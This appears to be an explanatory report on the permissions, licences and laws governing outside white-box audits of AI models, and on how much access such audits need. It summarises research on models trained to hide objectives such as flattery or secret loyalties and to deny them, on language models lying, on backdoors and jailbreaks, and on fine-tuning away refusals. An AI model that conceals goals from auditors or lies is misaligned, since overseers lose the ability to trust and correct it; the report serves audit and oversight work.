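# Examining another party's AI model from the inside: permission, privacy and legal limits

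## What white-box analysis is and what can restrict it

White-box analysis studies an AI model from the inside. The analyst reads the numbers the model learned in training and the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer, rather than judging the model only by its answers. Researchers use it to look for hidden failures and to trace a behaviour to its cause. Companies routinely study their own models this way. An outsider needs both access to the numbers and a legal right to examine them, and the law on that right is spread across half a dozen fields. In this report, the auditor is the outsider, who may be an evaluator, an academic, a regulator's expert or a court-appointed expert. The owner is the company or person that controls the numbers, whether or not the law treats the numbers as property.

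### Weights, activations and gradients

Take a toy model that scores loan applications. It receives an applicant's income (3) and debt (1), computes two intermediate values and combines them into a score:

- first intermediate value: 0.5 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 0.5
- second intermediate value: 0.2 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.0
- score: 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1.0 = 2.0

The six multipliers (0.5, −1, 0.2, 0.4, 2 and 1) are the weights, which were set in training and are the same for every applicant. The values 0.5 and 1.0 are activations, which exist only while the model processes this applicant. A gradient measures how fast the score changes when one of the numbers used to compute it changes slightly. Raising the debt from 1 to 1.1 lowers the score from 2.0 to 1.84, so the gradient with respect to debt is −1.6. Raising the first weight from 0.5 to 0.51 increases the score from 2.0 to 2.06, so the gradient with respect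 to that weight is 6. Developers train models by computing gradients for the weights and using them to adjust the weights. An auditor can use gradients for the inputs to search for a small change in an application that reverses the decision.

Someone who can only submit applications sees the inputs, 3 and 1, and the score, 2.0. Activations of 0.25 and 1.5 would have given the same score, so the applicant could not tell which activations the model had computed.

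A large language model works the same way, but with billions of weights or more and a simple non-linear step between its layers. One common version of this step turns negative values into zero, which would change nothing here. Anyone who has the weights and the architecture (the layout of the calculation) can run, alter and study the model.

### Kinds of access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) set out a vocabulary that later work on AI audits builds on. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as selected activations or the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access is full access to the model's weights, architecture, activations and gradients, including the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on new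 examples). Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, including training data, source code, documentation, logs and the results of the owner's own tests. It is separate from white-box access, so an auditor may have all of a model's weights and still know nothing about its training data.

Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, where the auditor can run any computation on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights. They say this allows every white-box technique they list, including gradient-based attacks and fine-tuning. It is an obvious compromise because an owner's main fear is usually theft.

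Other writers use these terms differently. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the British security think tank RUSI, count training data and development documents as part of white-box access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use "grey-box" for cases where a firm holds a system's logs and prompts but none of the model's internals. In the vocabulary above, that is black-box access plus some outside-the-box access. Because usage varies, an access agreement that lists the items to be provided is less likely to lead to a dispute than one that promises only "grey-box access". Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that model owners often restricted auditors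 to black-box access.

### The model and the system around it

Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a model is an essential component of an AI system but not a system on its own. It becomes one when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that the boundary between model and system is often ambiguous. They propose that the model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture, and that the system is the model plus everything else, including the interface. Hurel and colleagues make much the same distinction and count safety filters and data pipelines as part of the system.

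The boundary between a model and the system built around it can also matter in court. A Chinese court convicted the developers of the chat application AlienChat of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court placed the fault with the system's developer rather than the underlying model, because components of the system had drawn out the behaviour. An auditor who had read only the weights could have missed the cause.

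Models also differ in who can obtain the weights. The owner of a closed model withholds them and gives the public access through a chat product or an API, an interface through which other software sends requests. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, usually under a licence with conditions. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a paper on a fully documented training run, lists Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM as open-weight models and distinguishes them from models whose whole training process is public. Owners of open-weight models disclose their training data and methods to varying degrees. Downloading the weights therefore gives an auditor immediate white-box access, but often very little outside-the-box access.

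### Why a customer usually cannot give permission

Many organisations that use AI run another company's closed model, so they can normally give an auditor permission to examine only the parts of the system they control. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical case in which a financial advisory firm deploys another company's assistant, which begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm can hand over the logs, the prompts, the document store the assistant searched and the record of its actions, but it cannot inspect the model. If the cause is poisoned fine-tuning data, only the model's provider has the internal evidence to test for it.

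Customers who use a model through an API never receive its weights, so they cannot examine it from the inside. Their contract may also prohibit them from trying. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, a business customer obtains "only a limited right to use the Services" and may not reverse engineer them, which the agreement defines to include model extraction and any other attempt to discover the underlying components. Because the customer has no right to reverse engineer the services, it cannot grant that right to anyone else.

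A customer may not be free to help an auditor. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to reverse engineer the services or to support a third party's attempt to do so. ConductAtlas, a website that records companies' terms, has a 2026 entry with the same clause. If an audit counts as reverse engineering, a customer who assists the auditor is also in breach. Cloud resale adds another party. Microsoft's *model specific terms* forbid customers to let any third party decompile or alter the models of Black Forest Labs, a separate developer, unless the service itself enables it or Black Forest Labs expressly authorises it. The customer cannot give that authorisation and, on this wording, neither can Microsoft.

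Restrictions can also apply when the weights are on one's own machines. Mistral AI (2026), a French developer, lets some customers run its products on their own infrastructure. Under the terms in force since 25 March 2026, these customers must immediately report any suspected or actual unauthorised access to the weights. The terms also give Mistral AI, as the owner, the right to audit the customer by inspecting its premises and computer systems once a year, on ten business days' notice.

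The answer changes if the firm trained the model itself, chose an open-weight one, or bargained for audit rights before it signed.

### What can restrict an auditor

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK Computer Misuse Act 1990 are the main statutes in those countries that punish people for accessing a computer without authorisation. They matter most to an auditor who wants access to an owner's servers, and hardly apply to one who studies a downloaded file on their own computer. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, reports that independent researchers still feared the US statute even after a Supreme Court decision that may have narrowed it.

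Copyright restricts copying and adapting protected works. It covers source code that people wrote, but whether it covers model weights is unsettled. Separate rules forbid circumvention, which means bypassing a technical measure, such as encryption, that controls access to a copyrighted work.

Contracts bind the people who agree to them, and a person who breaches one usually faces a closed account or a claim for damages. OpenAI's agreement generally excludes claims for lost profits and other indirect losses, but that exclusion does not protect a customer who breaks the ban on reverse engineering. The ban does not apply where applicable law overrides it.

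A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The weights of a closed model can qualify, as can training methods and internal test results. Weights that the owner has published for download are no longer secret, although the methods used to train them may still be secret.

Data protection law, chiefly the GDPR in the EU and its UK counterpart, governs what anyone may do with information about identifiable people. Such information appears in logs and training data, and sometimes in the weights, when a model has retained passages of its training text. NTIA gives the example of an auditor who may need loan applicants' personal data to test a lending system for discrimination.

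Export controls can require a government licence before someone sends sensitive technology abroad or, under US rules, shares it with a foreign national inside the country. An international audit team may therefore need a licence even if no file crosses a border. Export controls also limit what an auditor can submit to a model. For example, OpenAI's customers may not submit material that needs a government licence for release or export.

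### Where authorisation comes from

An auditor can get authorisation from a licence, the owner's consent, a statute or a court order, each of which permits different acts by different people.

A licence lets anyone who meets its terms use the model in the ways it allows, typically to run, study and modify the weights, without asking the owner first. But when an owner gives consent, it is to particular people for a particular job. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers who grant access to non-public information typically do so through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that these developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

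Some statutes create exceptions that let a person who meets certain conditions do something the law would otherwise forbid. Others give a public body the power to demand access. The EU's AI Act does the latter by empowering the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, with enforcement powers that begin on 2 August 2026, as BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. Only the Commission and the experts it appoints can use that power, so a university researcher cannot invoke it. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, gives researchers a route to data from very large online platforms, and NTIA cites it as a precedent. But a right to a platform's data is much more limited than a right to read a model's weights.

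A court order is narrower still. It can make a party to a dispute produce specified material and let a named expert examine it for that case. Casper and colleagues cite EU liability rules as one basis on which people claiming damages may obtain evidence. An expert who kept the weights afterwards for a research project would need new authorisation.

No single authorisation removes every restriction. The model owner's consent can resolve contract and trade-secret problems, as well as computer-crime problems on the owner's own servers. But the owner cannot waive the data protection rights of people whose data is in the logs, or grant an export licence.

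A hospital that buys a vendor's model has to plan for white-box analysis before it signs the contract. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises buyers of AI services to write audit rights into the contract, along with enough logging to meet their own legal duties. The contract needs to name the weights explicitly, since a general audit clause may not cover them. Some questions can be answered without the weights. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), a language model with a calculator and query access carried out a routine audit of clinical prediction networks from start to finish without the model files. However, it reported noise and training artefacts as faithfully as the patterns the researchers had planted, so someone still had to judge which findings were meaningful.

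After an incident, an outside investigator with no legal powers needs the provider's cooperation to examine anything beyond the model's inputs and outputs. A regulator or litigant may be able to compel that cooperation. Dehghantanha and Homayoun found no standard procedure for providers to disclose evidence.

| Situation | Usual source of authorisation | Who may act, and how far |
|---|---|---|
| A downloaded open-weight model | The licence | Anyone within its terms, for the uses it allows |
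| A closed model behind an interface | The owner's consent; the terms of service cover only ordinary queries | The auditors the owner accepts, within the agreed scope |
| A vendor's model in a hospital | The vendor's consent for the weights, preferably in the purchase contract | The hospital's chosen auditor, if the contract allows it; the hospital can open its own logs and prompts, subject to patients' data rights |
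| A model under investigation after an incident | A statute or court order, where the owner does not consent | The regulator or the expert named in the order, for that inquiry only |

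## Deciding how much access an audit needs

An auditor who asks for "white-box access" without giving specifics gives the owner an easy reason to refuse. A request for one layer of activations on 500 listed prompts, to test whether an assistant lies, is harder to refuse because the owner can check what each item is for and what it would reveal. Stating the purpose also helps a regulator decide whether a demand is proportionate, and helps a data protection officer decide whether the audit needs personal data at all. The auditor should therefore decide what the audit is meant to find out before looking for a licence, contract or statute. Brundage and colleagues recommend access in proportion to the risk that people believe a system poses before the audit, and to the confidence they want in the result. To turn that principle into a list of items, an auditor needs evidence about what each kind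 of access makes it possible to learn.

### The case against relying on queries

The argument that black-box audits are insufficient goes back to Casper and colleagues. Queries can reveal a failure, but without further assumptions, no finite number of them can show that a model has none. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, so they tend to miss backdoors (behaviours that only a hidden trigger sets off) and unusual jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards). An owner who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking a language model to explain its answers helps little, because its explanations often do not match how it computed those answers.

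One example is a model that may tell conservatives and liberals what each wants to hear. An auditor who can only query the model can collect conversations and look for pandering. An auditor who can also see its activations, the values it computes internally, can train a classifier to guess the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander. This is stronger evidence than a set of harmless conversations, though the classifier could also fail because it is too weak. If the classifier succeeds, that does not prove that the model uses the information.

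Casper and colleagues also matched audit techniques to the access they require:

| What the auditor wants to do | Least access that allows it |
|---|---|
| Run test sets, attack by hand, or reuse an attack built on another model | Black-box |
| Search for attacks using the model's token probabilities | Grey-box |
| Use gradients to build attacks, study internal mechanisms, or fine-tune | De facto white-box |
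| Check training data, source code or development methods | Outside-the-box |
| Copy the weights | Full white-box |

Very few audit questions need the access in the bottom row. The paper also acknowledges that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones. An auditor can sometimes develop attacks on an open-weight model and then try them on the closed one, which is how researchers produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2.

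*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defends black-box access as the minimum an audit needs because it produces evidence about the actual system, works with any architecture, and carries less risk than deeper access. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs more.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), often cited on how much access an audit needs, describes an auditing game in which teams investigated a language model with a hidden objective. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), auditors with the weights and the training data found the objective, while the team limited to API access did not. This result supports giving auditors more than API access, but it does not show that the weights made the difference, because the successful auditors also had the training data.

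In a larger test, a tool that used no model internals outperformed the white-box methods. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and was further trained not to confess it. An automated investigator, itself a language model, examined each version and then made ten guesses. It named the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text.

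Tools that read or altered activations helped on only some models. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. One tool, which pushed activations towards honesty, cut overall success to 22.3%.

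These figures measure how well the tools worked when used by one fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often underused good evidence or could not separate it from noise, so a skilled human might get more from the same activations. The best-performing "black-box" tool also needs control over the raw text that enters the model. A consumer chat window does not offer that control, so even an auditor who does not want access to the model's internals may need more than a customer's account.

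### What access, data and compute each buy

Goyal and colleagues tried to quantify how much access an audit needs. They represent the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that takes whatever the auditor can obtain from the target model and returns a verdict. They vary three resources together: how far into the model the probe can read, how many queries it can make, and how many weights the probe has, which stands for the auditor's computing power.

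The lowest level of access is the model's final output. The next level adds the raw score or the probabilities behind that output. Further levels add the hidden layers, the intermediate stages of the calculation, one at a time from the output back towards the input. For every combination of resources, the experiment was run 64 times with different random splits and starting points, and the probe was scored on cases it had not trained on.

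Combinations of access depth and query count that score equally form a curve. If one curve includes both deep access with few queries and shallow access with many, an auditor can trade depth for queries. This isn't possible when no number of queries with shallow access reaches the same score.

**Fairness.** The first task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a lender's model approves 60% of one group and 45% of another, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe had at least 10,000 weights. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected, since the gap is a property of the model's outputs and the main difficulty is seeing enough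 of them. An auditor estimating this gap should usually use its bargaining power to get more queries.

In the manipulated-answers test, a dishonest developer receives one input but returns the model's response to another, chosen to flip the decision while looking plausible. The probe had to detect the switch across 1,500 small classifiers, with 1 to 1,400 queries for each. The measure was AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

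With only the model's yes-or-no prediction, the probe stayed at about 0.50 however many queries or weights it had. Averaged over the other resources, adding the raw score raised the result by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output by 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by another 0.05. Extra queries stopped helping much after about 100. Access was therefore decisive. The layer nearest the input helped because it probably still carried traces of the real input. However, the developer in this experiment hands over genuine activations from the wrong input, and one who invented activations to fit the query would be harder to catch.

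The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (the numbers are billions of weights). The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public dataset in which the model judges whether simple statements are true. A reply counted as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise got right. The probe had 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model, and received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

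Access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the AUROC on average, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts. Full access added 0.21 on Mistral but only 0.08 on Gemma, whose lies were easier to detect from the text.

Goyal and colleagues also tested the finished probes on new types of lie, in which models denied knowing a hazardous answer, chose a different option from their usual one when the user stated harmful intent, or misdescribed their own character. With all the data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the changed-option lies, the AUROC for Llama was 0.57 with text and token probabilities, but 0.49 with every layer, which is no better than guessing. On average, more transcripts also made hidden-layer probes slightly worse on new lies. The probes may have partly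 learned to recognise an instruction to deceive, which is absent when a model lies for some other reason.

### How far one resource can replace another

Goyal and colleagues describe access, data and compute as "fungible", with an exchange rate between them. This is useful in negotiation, because an owner who refuses to expose internals might agree to a larger query allowance or pay for computing time. Goyal and colleagues want auditing rules to specify access, data and compute together for each purpose, instead of fixing model access on its own.

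Their results only partly support the idea that deeper access can be replaced. In the manipulation task, nothing makes up for having only the prediction. In the fairness task, deeper access helps little in the first place. Only in lie detection can it be partly replaced, at a rate that varies from model to model.

The evidence is also narrow. The small classifiers had five inputs and three hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units, and were trained on synthetic data. The language-model results cover only one audit objective and use benchmark transcripts. None of the experiments gave the probe access to gradients, fine-tuning, the weights themselves or the training data, so they leave much of the argument by Casper and colleagues unaddressed. The scores are best read as lower bounds, since a better method might do more with the same resources.

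An auditor negotiating access to a closed model cannot draw the curves for that model, because doing so requires full access and known right answers. The auditor has to use curves from open-weight models instead, and the difference between Mistral and Gemma shows how badly one model's figures can fit another.

### Access levels and assurance levels

Two papers from January 2026 offer ready-made scales. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels for testing dangerous capabilities. Each combines model access with information and time:

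- **AL1** gives black-box access to several versions of the model, including versions without safety training, and lets the evaluator read the model's written reasoning and switch off its filters. The owner also supplies basic information, such as the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model), and allows at least 20 business days. The level might suit a minor update or a low-risk model.
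- **AL2** adds token probabilities, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks its words, and a detailed account of the owner's test methods. It might suit a release with a significant jump in capability.
- **AL3** adds full activations and gradients, a breakdown of the training data, complete internal test reports and more than 20 business days. It might suit a case where the decision to deploy depends on the result.

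Charnock and colleagues judged that companies could already provide AL2. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model, and noted that evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had received a week of access.

Brundage and colleagues instead grade how much confidence a reader can place in an audit's conclusions about a whole company. They call their grades AI Assurance Levels and stress that the cost estimates are very uncertain.

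| Level | Access and duration | Rough cost | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box, a few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Capabilities that take sophisticated prompting or training to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box, at least several months | $1 million or more | Problems in systems nobody sampled; sophisticated fraud |
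| AAL-3, high | White-box for all models, several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks of models, hardware and facilities | Several million dollars a year | Wholly new methods of evasion |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI (systems no more than about a year behind the best) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of these systems. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

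The numbers in AL and AAL levels do not correspond, though the two scales look alike. Brundage and colleagues include logits, the raw scores behind token probabilities, in the black-box access of AAL-1. Charnock and colleagues class both logits and token probabilities as grey-box, and token probabilities first appear in AL2. They also treat fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box, whereas Casper and colleagues require at least de facto white-box access for it. Work at AL3 can last little more than a month, but AAL-3 takes years. A request for a single layer of activations has no obvious place in the access levels, because Charnock and colleagues list inner activations as a grey-box method but leave them out of AL2 and grant all of them at AL3. This is another reason to list the items needed in a request instead of naming a level.

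Charnock and colleagues write that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable". For example, backdoors remain very hard to find through queries, even for someone with the full training dataset. Charnock and colleagues compare model access with information and time, while Goyal and colleagues compare it with queries and computing power, so the two papers conflict less than they seem to. Charnock and colleagues also accept that deeper access can partly make up for a short evaluation. The manipulation task gives some experimental support to their caution about substitution.

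Neither scale settles how much access is enough. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", which leaves the parties to argue over what is "sufficient". The word "appropriate" in the EU's code of practice is similarly open to dispute. Charnock and colleagues leave the conditions for deeper access to future research. Brundage and colleagues make two recommendations but otherwise decline to say which companies need which level. An auditor therefore has to justify the access requested by the question the audit is meant to answer.

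### A worked example: does the assistant lie?

Suppose an auditor wants to test a company's deployed assistant for lying, and has only the text of 100 transcripts, each labelled honest or a lie. The largest probe in experiments by Goyal and colleagues had an average AUROC of 0.70 under these conditions. The auditor could either collect 2,900 more labelled transcripts or ask the owner for internal data on the original 100.

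| Model | 3,000 transcripts, text only | 3,000 transcripts, text and token probabilities | 100 transcripts, plus one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, plus one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Llama 70B | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

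The last two columns include token probabilities as well as the layer. On average, an auditor does better with one layer and 100 transcripts than with 3,000 transcripts and no layer. The advantage is large for Qwen but disappears for Gemma, and for Mistral an auditor with token probabilities and 3,000 transcripts does better than one with the layer and only 100. The text-only scores might also have improved with more varied transcripts, because the 3,000 covered only about 300 different statements per model.

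An audit can require little data from the model's owner. Goyal and colleagues averaged the layer's activations over each reply, compressed the result to 256 numbers, and summarised the token probabilities in eight more. An owner who ran those steps in-house would hand over 264 numbers per reply and no weights.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.92 is less useful than it sounds when lies are rare. If 100 of 10,000 replies are lies, a detector that catches 90% of the lies and wrongly flags 10% of the honest replies will flag 90 lies and 990 honest replies. Someone would have to read about twelve flagged replies to find each lie.

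The bigger risk is training on the wrong kind of lie. Few customers instruct an assistant to deceive them, so the figures in the table probably overstate how well both options would work in practice. If the concern is that the assistant denies knowing things under pressure, the auditor needs examples of that. The auditor can collect them through black-box queries, by asking a question several times in a neutral setting to establish the model's usual answer, then asking it under pressure and labelling the replies that contradict that answer. Both options require these queries.

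A sensible first request would then cover token probabilities and one layer near the output, for a few hundred of those transcripts. The auditor should hold out some transcripts, including lies of another type, and use them to compare the probe with a text-only version. If the layer adds nothing, the auditor can drop the request for internals and spend the money on queries. If it helps, the auditor should next ask for a layer from the middle of the model, since a layer 60% of the way through Mistral added a further 0.01 to 0.02.

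## Analysing open-weight models under their licences

If the assistant in the last example ran on an open-weight model, the auditor could read every layer without asking anyone. Most licences give researchers broad permission, but some forbid a few kinds of test, and an owner can license only the rights it holds.

### Finding the release and its terms

A model's licence can depend on its version as well as its family name, such as "Llama", because owners change their terms between versions. Meta released the first Llama in February 2023 for research only and allowed commercial use from Llama 2 onwards, according to SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide*. Under the Llama 3 licence, Meta forbids using the model's outputs to improve any other large language model. Meta dropped that ban in later versions. Google released Gemma 3 under its own terms and Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard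 open-source licence.

The terms also depend on where the auditor gets the model. For one Google model, NVIDIA lists its own trial terms for the service and its own licence for the model, with Apache 2.0 and two Gemma documents as "additional information". On Google's developer forum, a hobbyist, Dawid_M, asked about Gemma 4 in a post titled *GEMMA API. Important question*. The reply said that Google's API terms applied because the user was calling the model through an API and had not downloaded the weights.

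It's safest to download the model from the owner's repository and save the licence file the same day. The auditor should also record the repository's version identifier and a hash of every file. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing a single weight produces a different one. Without hashes, nobody can later confirm that the audited model is the one the owner released. Third parties often post compressed copies with the weights rounded to fewer bits. These copies have different hashes and slightly different activations, and the uploader may have attached the wrong licence.

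### Who may use the model

Some licences exclude certain people whatever they plan to do with the model. Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) resembles the short, permissive MIT licence, but it grants no rights to anyone whose company or employer has a global monthly revenue above $20 million. An academic can therefore study the model freely, but an auditor at a large accounting firm cannot, even for a small project. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) announced a model under the ordinary Apache 2.0 licence, which has no revenue limit.

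Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the licence's basic rights in multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from people domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. Both of the Llama 4 models that Meta released, Scout and Maverick, are multimodal, so a researcher living in Paris has no licence to audit them independently, although one in London does. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* also requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request a licence, but this will rarely affect an auditor.

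### What the licences allow

The table compares five sets of terms. CreativeML Open RAIL-M is a responsible-use licence, which permits most uses but lists forbidden ones. Early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion used it. Ergo is a coding model that Amazon released on 1 December 2026 (Amazon, 2026).

| Licence | Interpretability work | Fine-tuning for tests | Publishing modified weights |
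|---|---|---|---|
| MIT or Apache 2.0 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed with the licence and notices; Apache 2.0 also requires a notice on changed files |
| Llama 4 | Allowed outside the EU | Allowed outside the EU, except to remove safeguards | Allowed outside the EU with the licence, an attribution notice, a "Built with Llama" label and a name beginning with "Llama" |
| Gemma terms | Allowed | Allowed, except to defeat safety filters | Allowed if recipients must accept the same use restrictions |
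| CreativeML Open RAIL-M | Allowed | Allowed within the list of forbidden uses | Allowed if recipients must accept the same use restrictions |
| Ergo | Allowed | Allowed, except to bypass safeguards | Allowed with a copy of the licence |

Reading activations, training a probe on them and publishing the results raise few problems under any of these licences. None of the first four licences requires the owner's approval before publication, and Cornelißen's account of the Ergo licence, discussed below, mentions no such requirement. Fine-tuning is also widely allowed. Meta says developers may fine-tune Llama models if they follow the licence and the use policy. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 altered copies of Llama 3.3, which is the sort of work these licences permit.

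The conflicts arise when an audit has to make a model misbehave. A common safety test fine-tunes a model until it stops refusing harmful requests, to see what a malicious user could get from it. Meta's policy forbids intentionally removing safety measures, and Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids attempts to override safety filters. Neither has a general exception for safety research. Google's policy also bans generating content that infringes anyone's rights, so an auditor who prompts Gemma to recite a copyrighted song, to test whether it memorised the lyrics, arguably breaches the policy if the model recites them. Google reserves the right to change the policy, which is another reason to save a dated copy. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences forbid none of these tests.

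A model's licence may cover what an auditor publishes, such as a small file of weight changes or a simplified network that imitates part of the model. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* apply to "Model Derivatives", which include any model built by transferring patterns from Gemma's weights or outputs so that it performs similarly. A classifier that detects lies probably doesn't meet that definition, but a network trained to reproduce one of Gemma's layers might. The auditor would then have to pass on Google's restrictions to everyone who downloads the network, and could add only terms that do not conflict with Google's.

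Open RAIL-M requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of the model, which is awkward for auditors because an audit usually has to keep one version fixed. Responsible-use licences also differ from one another. SIL International, for example, adapted the format for models of indigenous languages, aiming to prevent harm to the communities that speak them. The auditor therefore has to read the list of use restrictions attached to the particular model.

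### Ergo's licence

Amazon publishes Ergo's 1.1 trillion weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Amazon Ergo* that anyone may use the model for research, fine-tune it, alter it, pass it on or sell it. Each copy must include the licence but need not credit Amazon. The terms do not cover the use of outputs to train other models, and they specify no governing law or court.

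The licence bars users from using Ergo to reconstruct its training data and from deliberately bypassing its safeguards. The first restriction seems to rule out memorisation tests, in which an auditor tries to recover training text from the model. The second seems to rule out jailbreak tests and fine-tuning to remove refusals. Altered copies without the safeguards were circulating on Hugging Face the day after release, and Cornelißen warns that anyone who uses them breaches the licence. An auditor who needs to run any of these tests should first ask Amazon for written permission.

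The licence also sets a revenue limit, but only for firms that host Ergo for other people's inputs. Such a firm needs a separate contract if it and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over twelve months from all their business. A large consultancy could analyse Ergo internally without that contract, but might need it to give a client online access to an altered version.

Cost may be a bigger obstacle than the licence. The smallest official version of Ergo is 626 GB and needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 chips or eight B200s. Using Ergo through Amazon's cloud service is much cheaper, at $1 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $3 per million output tokens, but it gives only black-box access.

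### Are weights protected by copyright?

All these licences assume that the owner has rights to license, but it is uncertain whether such rights exist in the weights themselves. Copyright generally protects a person's original expression. Training sets each weight automatically, without a person choosing its value, so copyright may not cover the weights.

Owners can reply that people chose the data, the architecture and the training method, and that these choices shaped the weights. But choosing a process does not necessarily make someone the author of what it produces. Owners can also argue that weights are part of a computer program, which copyright protects, but they then have to explain how a table of numbers counts as instructions.

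US law gives owners some reason to worry that copyright doesn't protect their models' weights. The US Copyright Office refuses to register works made purely by AI, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a challenge to that position, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*. But Thaler had named a machine as the sole author of a picture, and a developer has a much better claim to have shaped its model. UK law may favour owners more, because the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives copyright in some computer-generated works to whoever made the arrangements necessary to create them. Whether weights meet the Act's other conditions is unsettled.

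If weights have no copyright, part of the licence still works as a contract. Suppose a researcher accepts the Llama 4 terms and gives a copy of the model to a colleague who has never seen them. Meta could sue the researcher for breach of contract, but it would struggle to bring the same claim against the colleague. If the weights were under copyright, Meta could pursue both. Meta tries to narrow this gap by treating use of the model as acceptance of the terms, which is more likely to bind someone who knew about them. Copyright in the accompanying code and documentation would survive. An auditor using an MIT or Apache 2.0 model would lose nothing, since they would no longer need the licence's permission to use the weights.

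Planning an audit on the theory that anyone may use model weights without restriction would be unwise. Complying with the licence is usually easy, and an auditor who ignores it risks becoming the test case for that theory in court.

### Do weights contain copies of other people's works?

A model's owner can give permission only for its own rights. If the weights contain a songwriter's lyrics, the songwriter may object to copying the file, even if the model's licence allows it. The MIT licence, for example, expressly includes no warranty against infringement. Within a week of each other in November 2025, courts in London and Munich reached different conclusions on whether a model's weights can count as a copy of works it was trained on.

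In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the photo agency Getty argued that Stability AI infringed its copyright by bringing Stable Diffusion into the UK. Stability AI had trained the model abroad, so Getty relied on secondary infringement, which covers dealing in infringing copies that someone else may have made. The High Court accepted that an intangible file can be an "article" under the statute, but held that an infringing copy must actually be a copy. On the evidence, the weights had never contained or stored Getty's photographs, as Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty had pointed out that Stability AI copied the photographs during training, but the judge said this timing "is not enough", as quoted in Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*.

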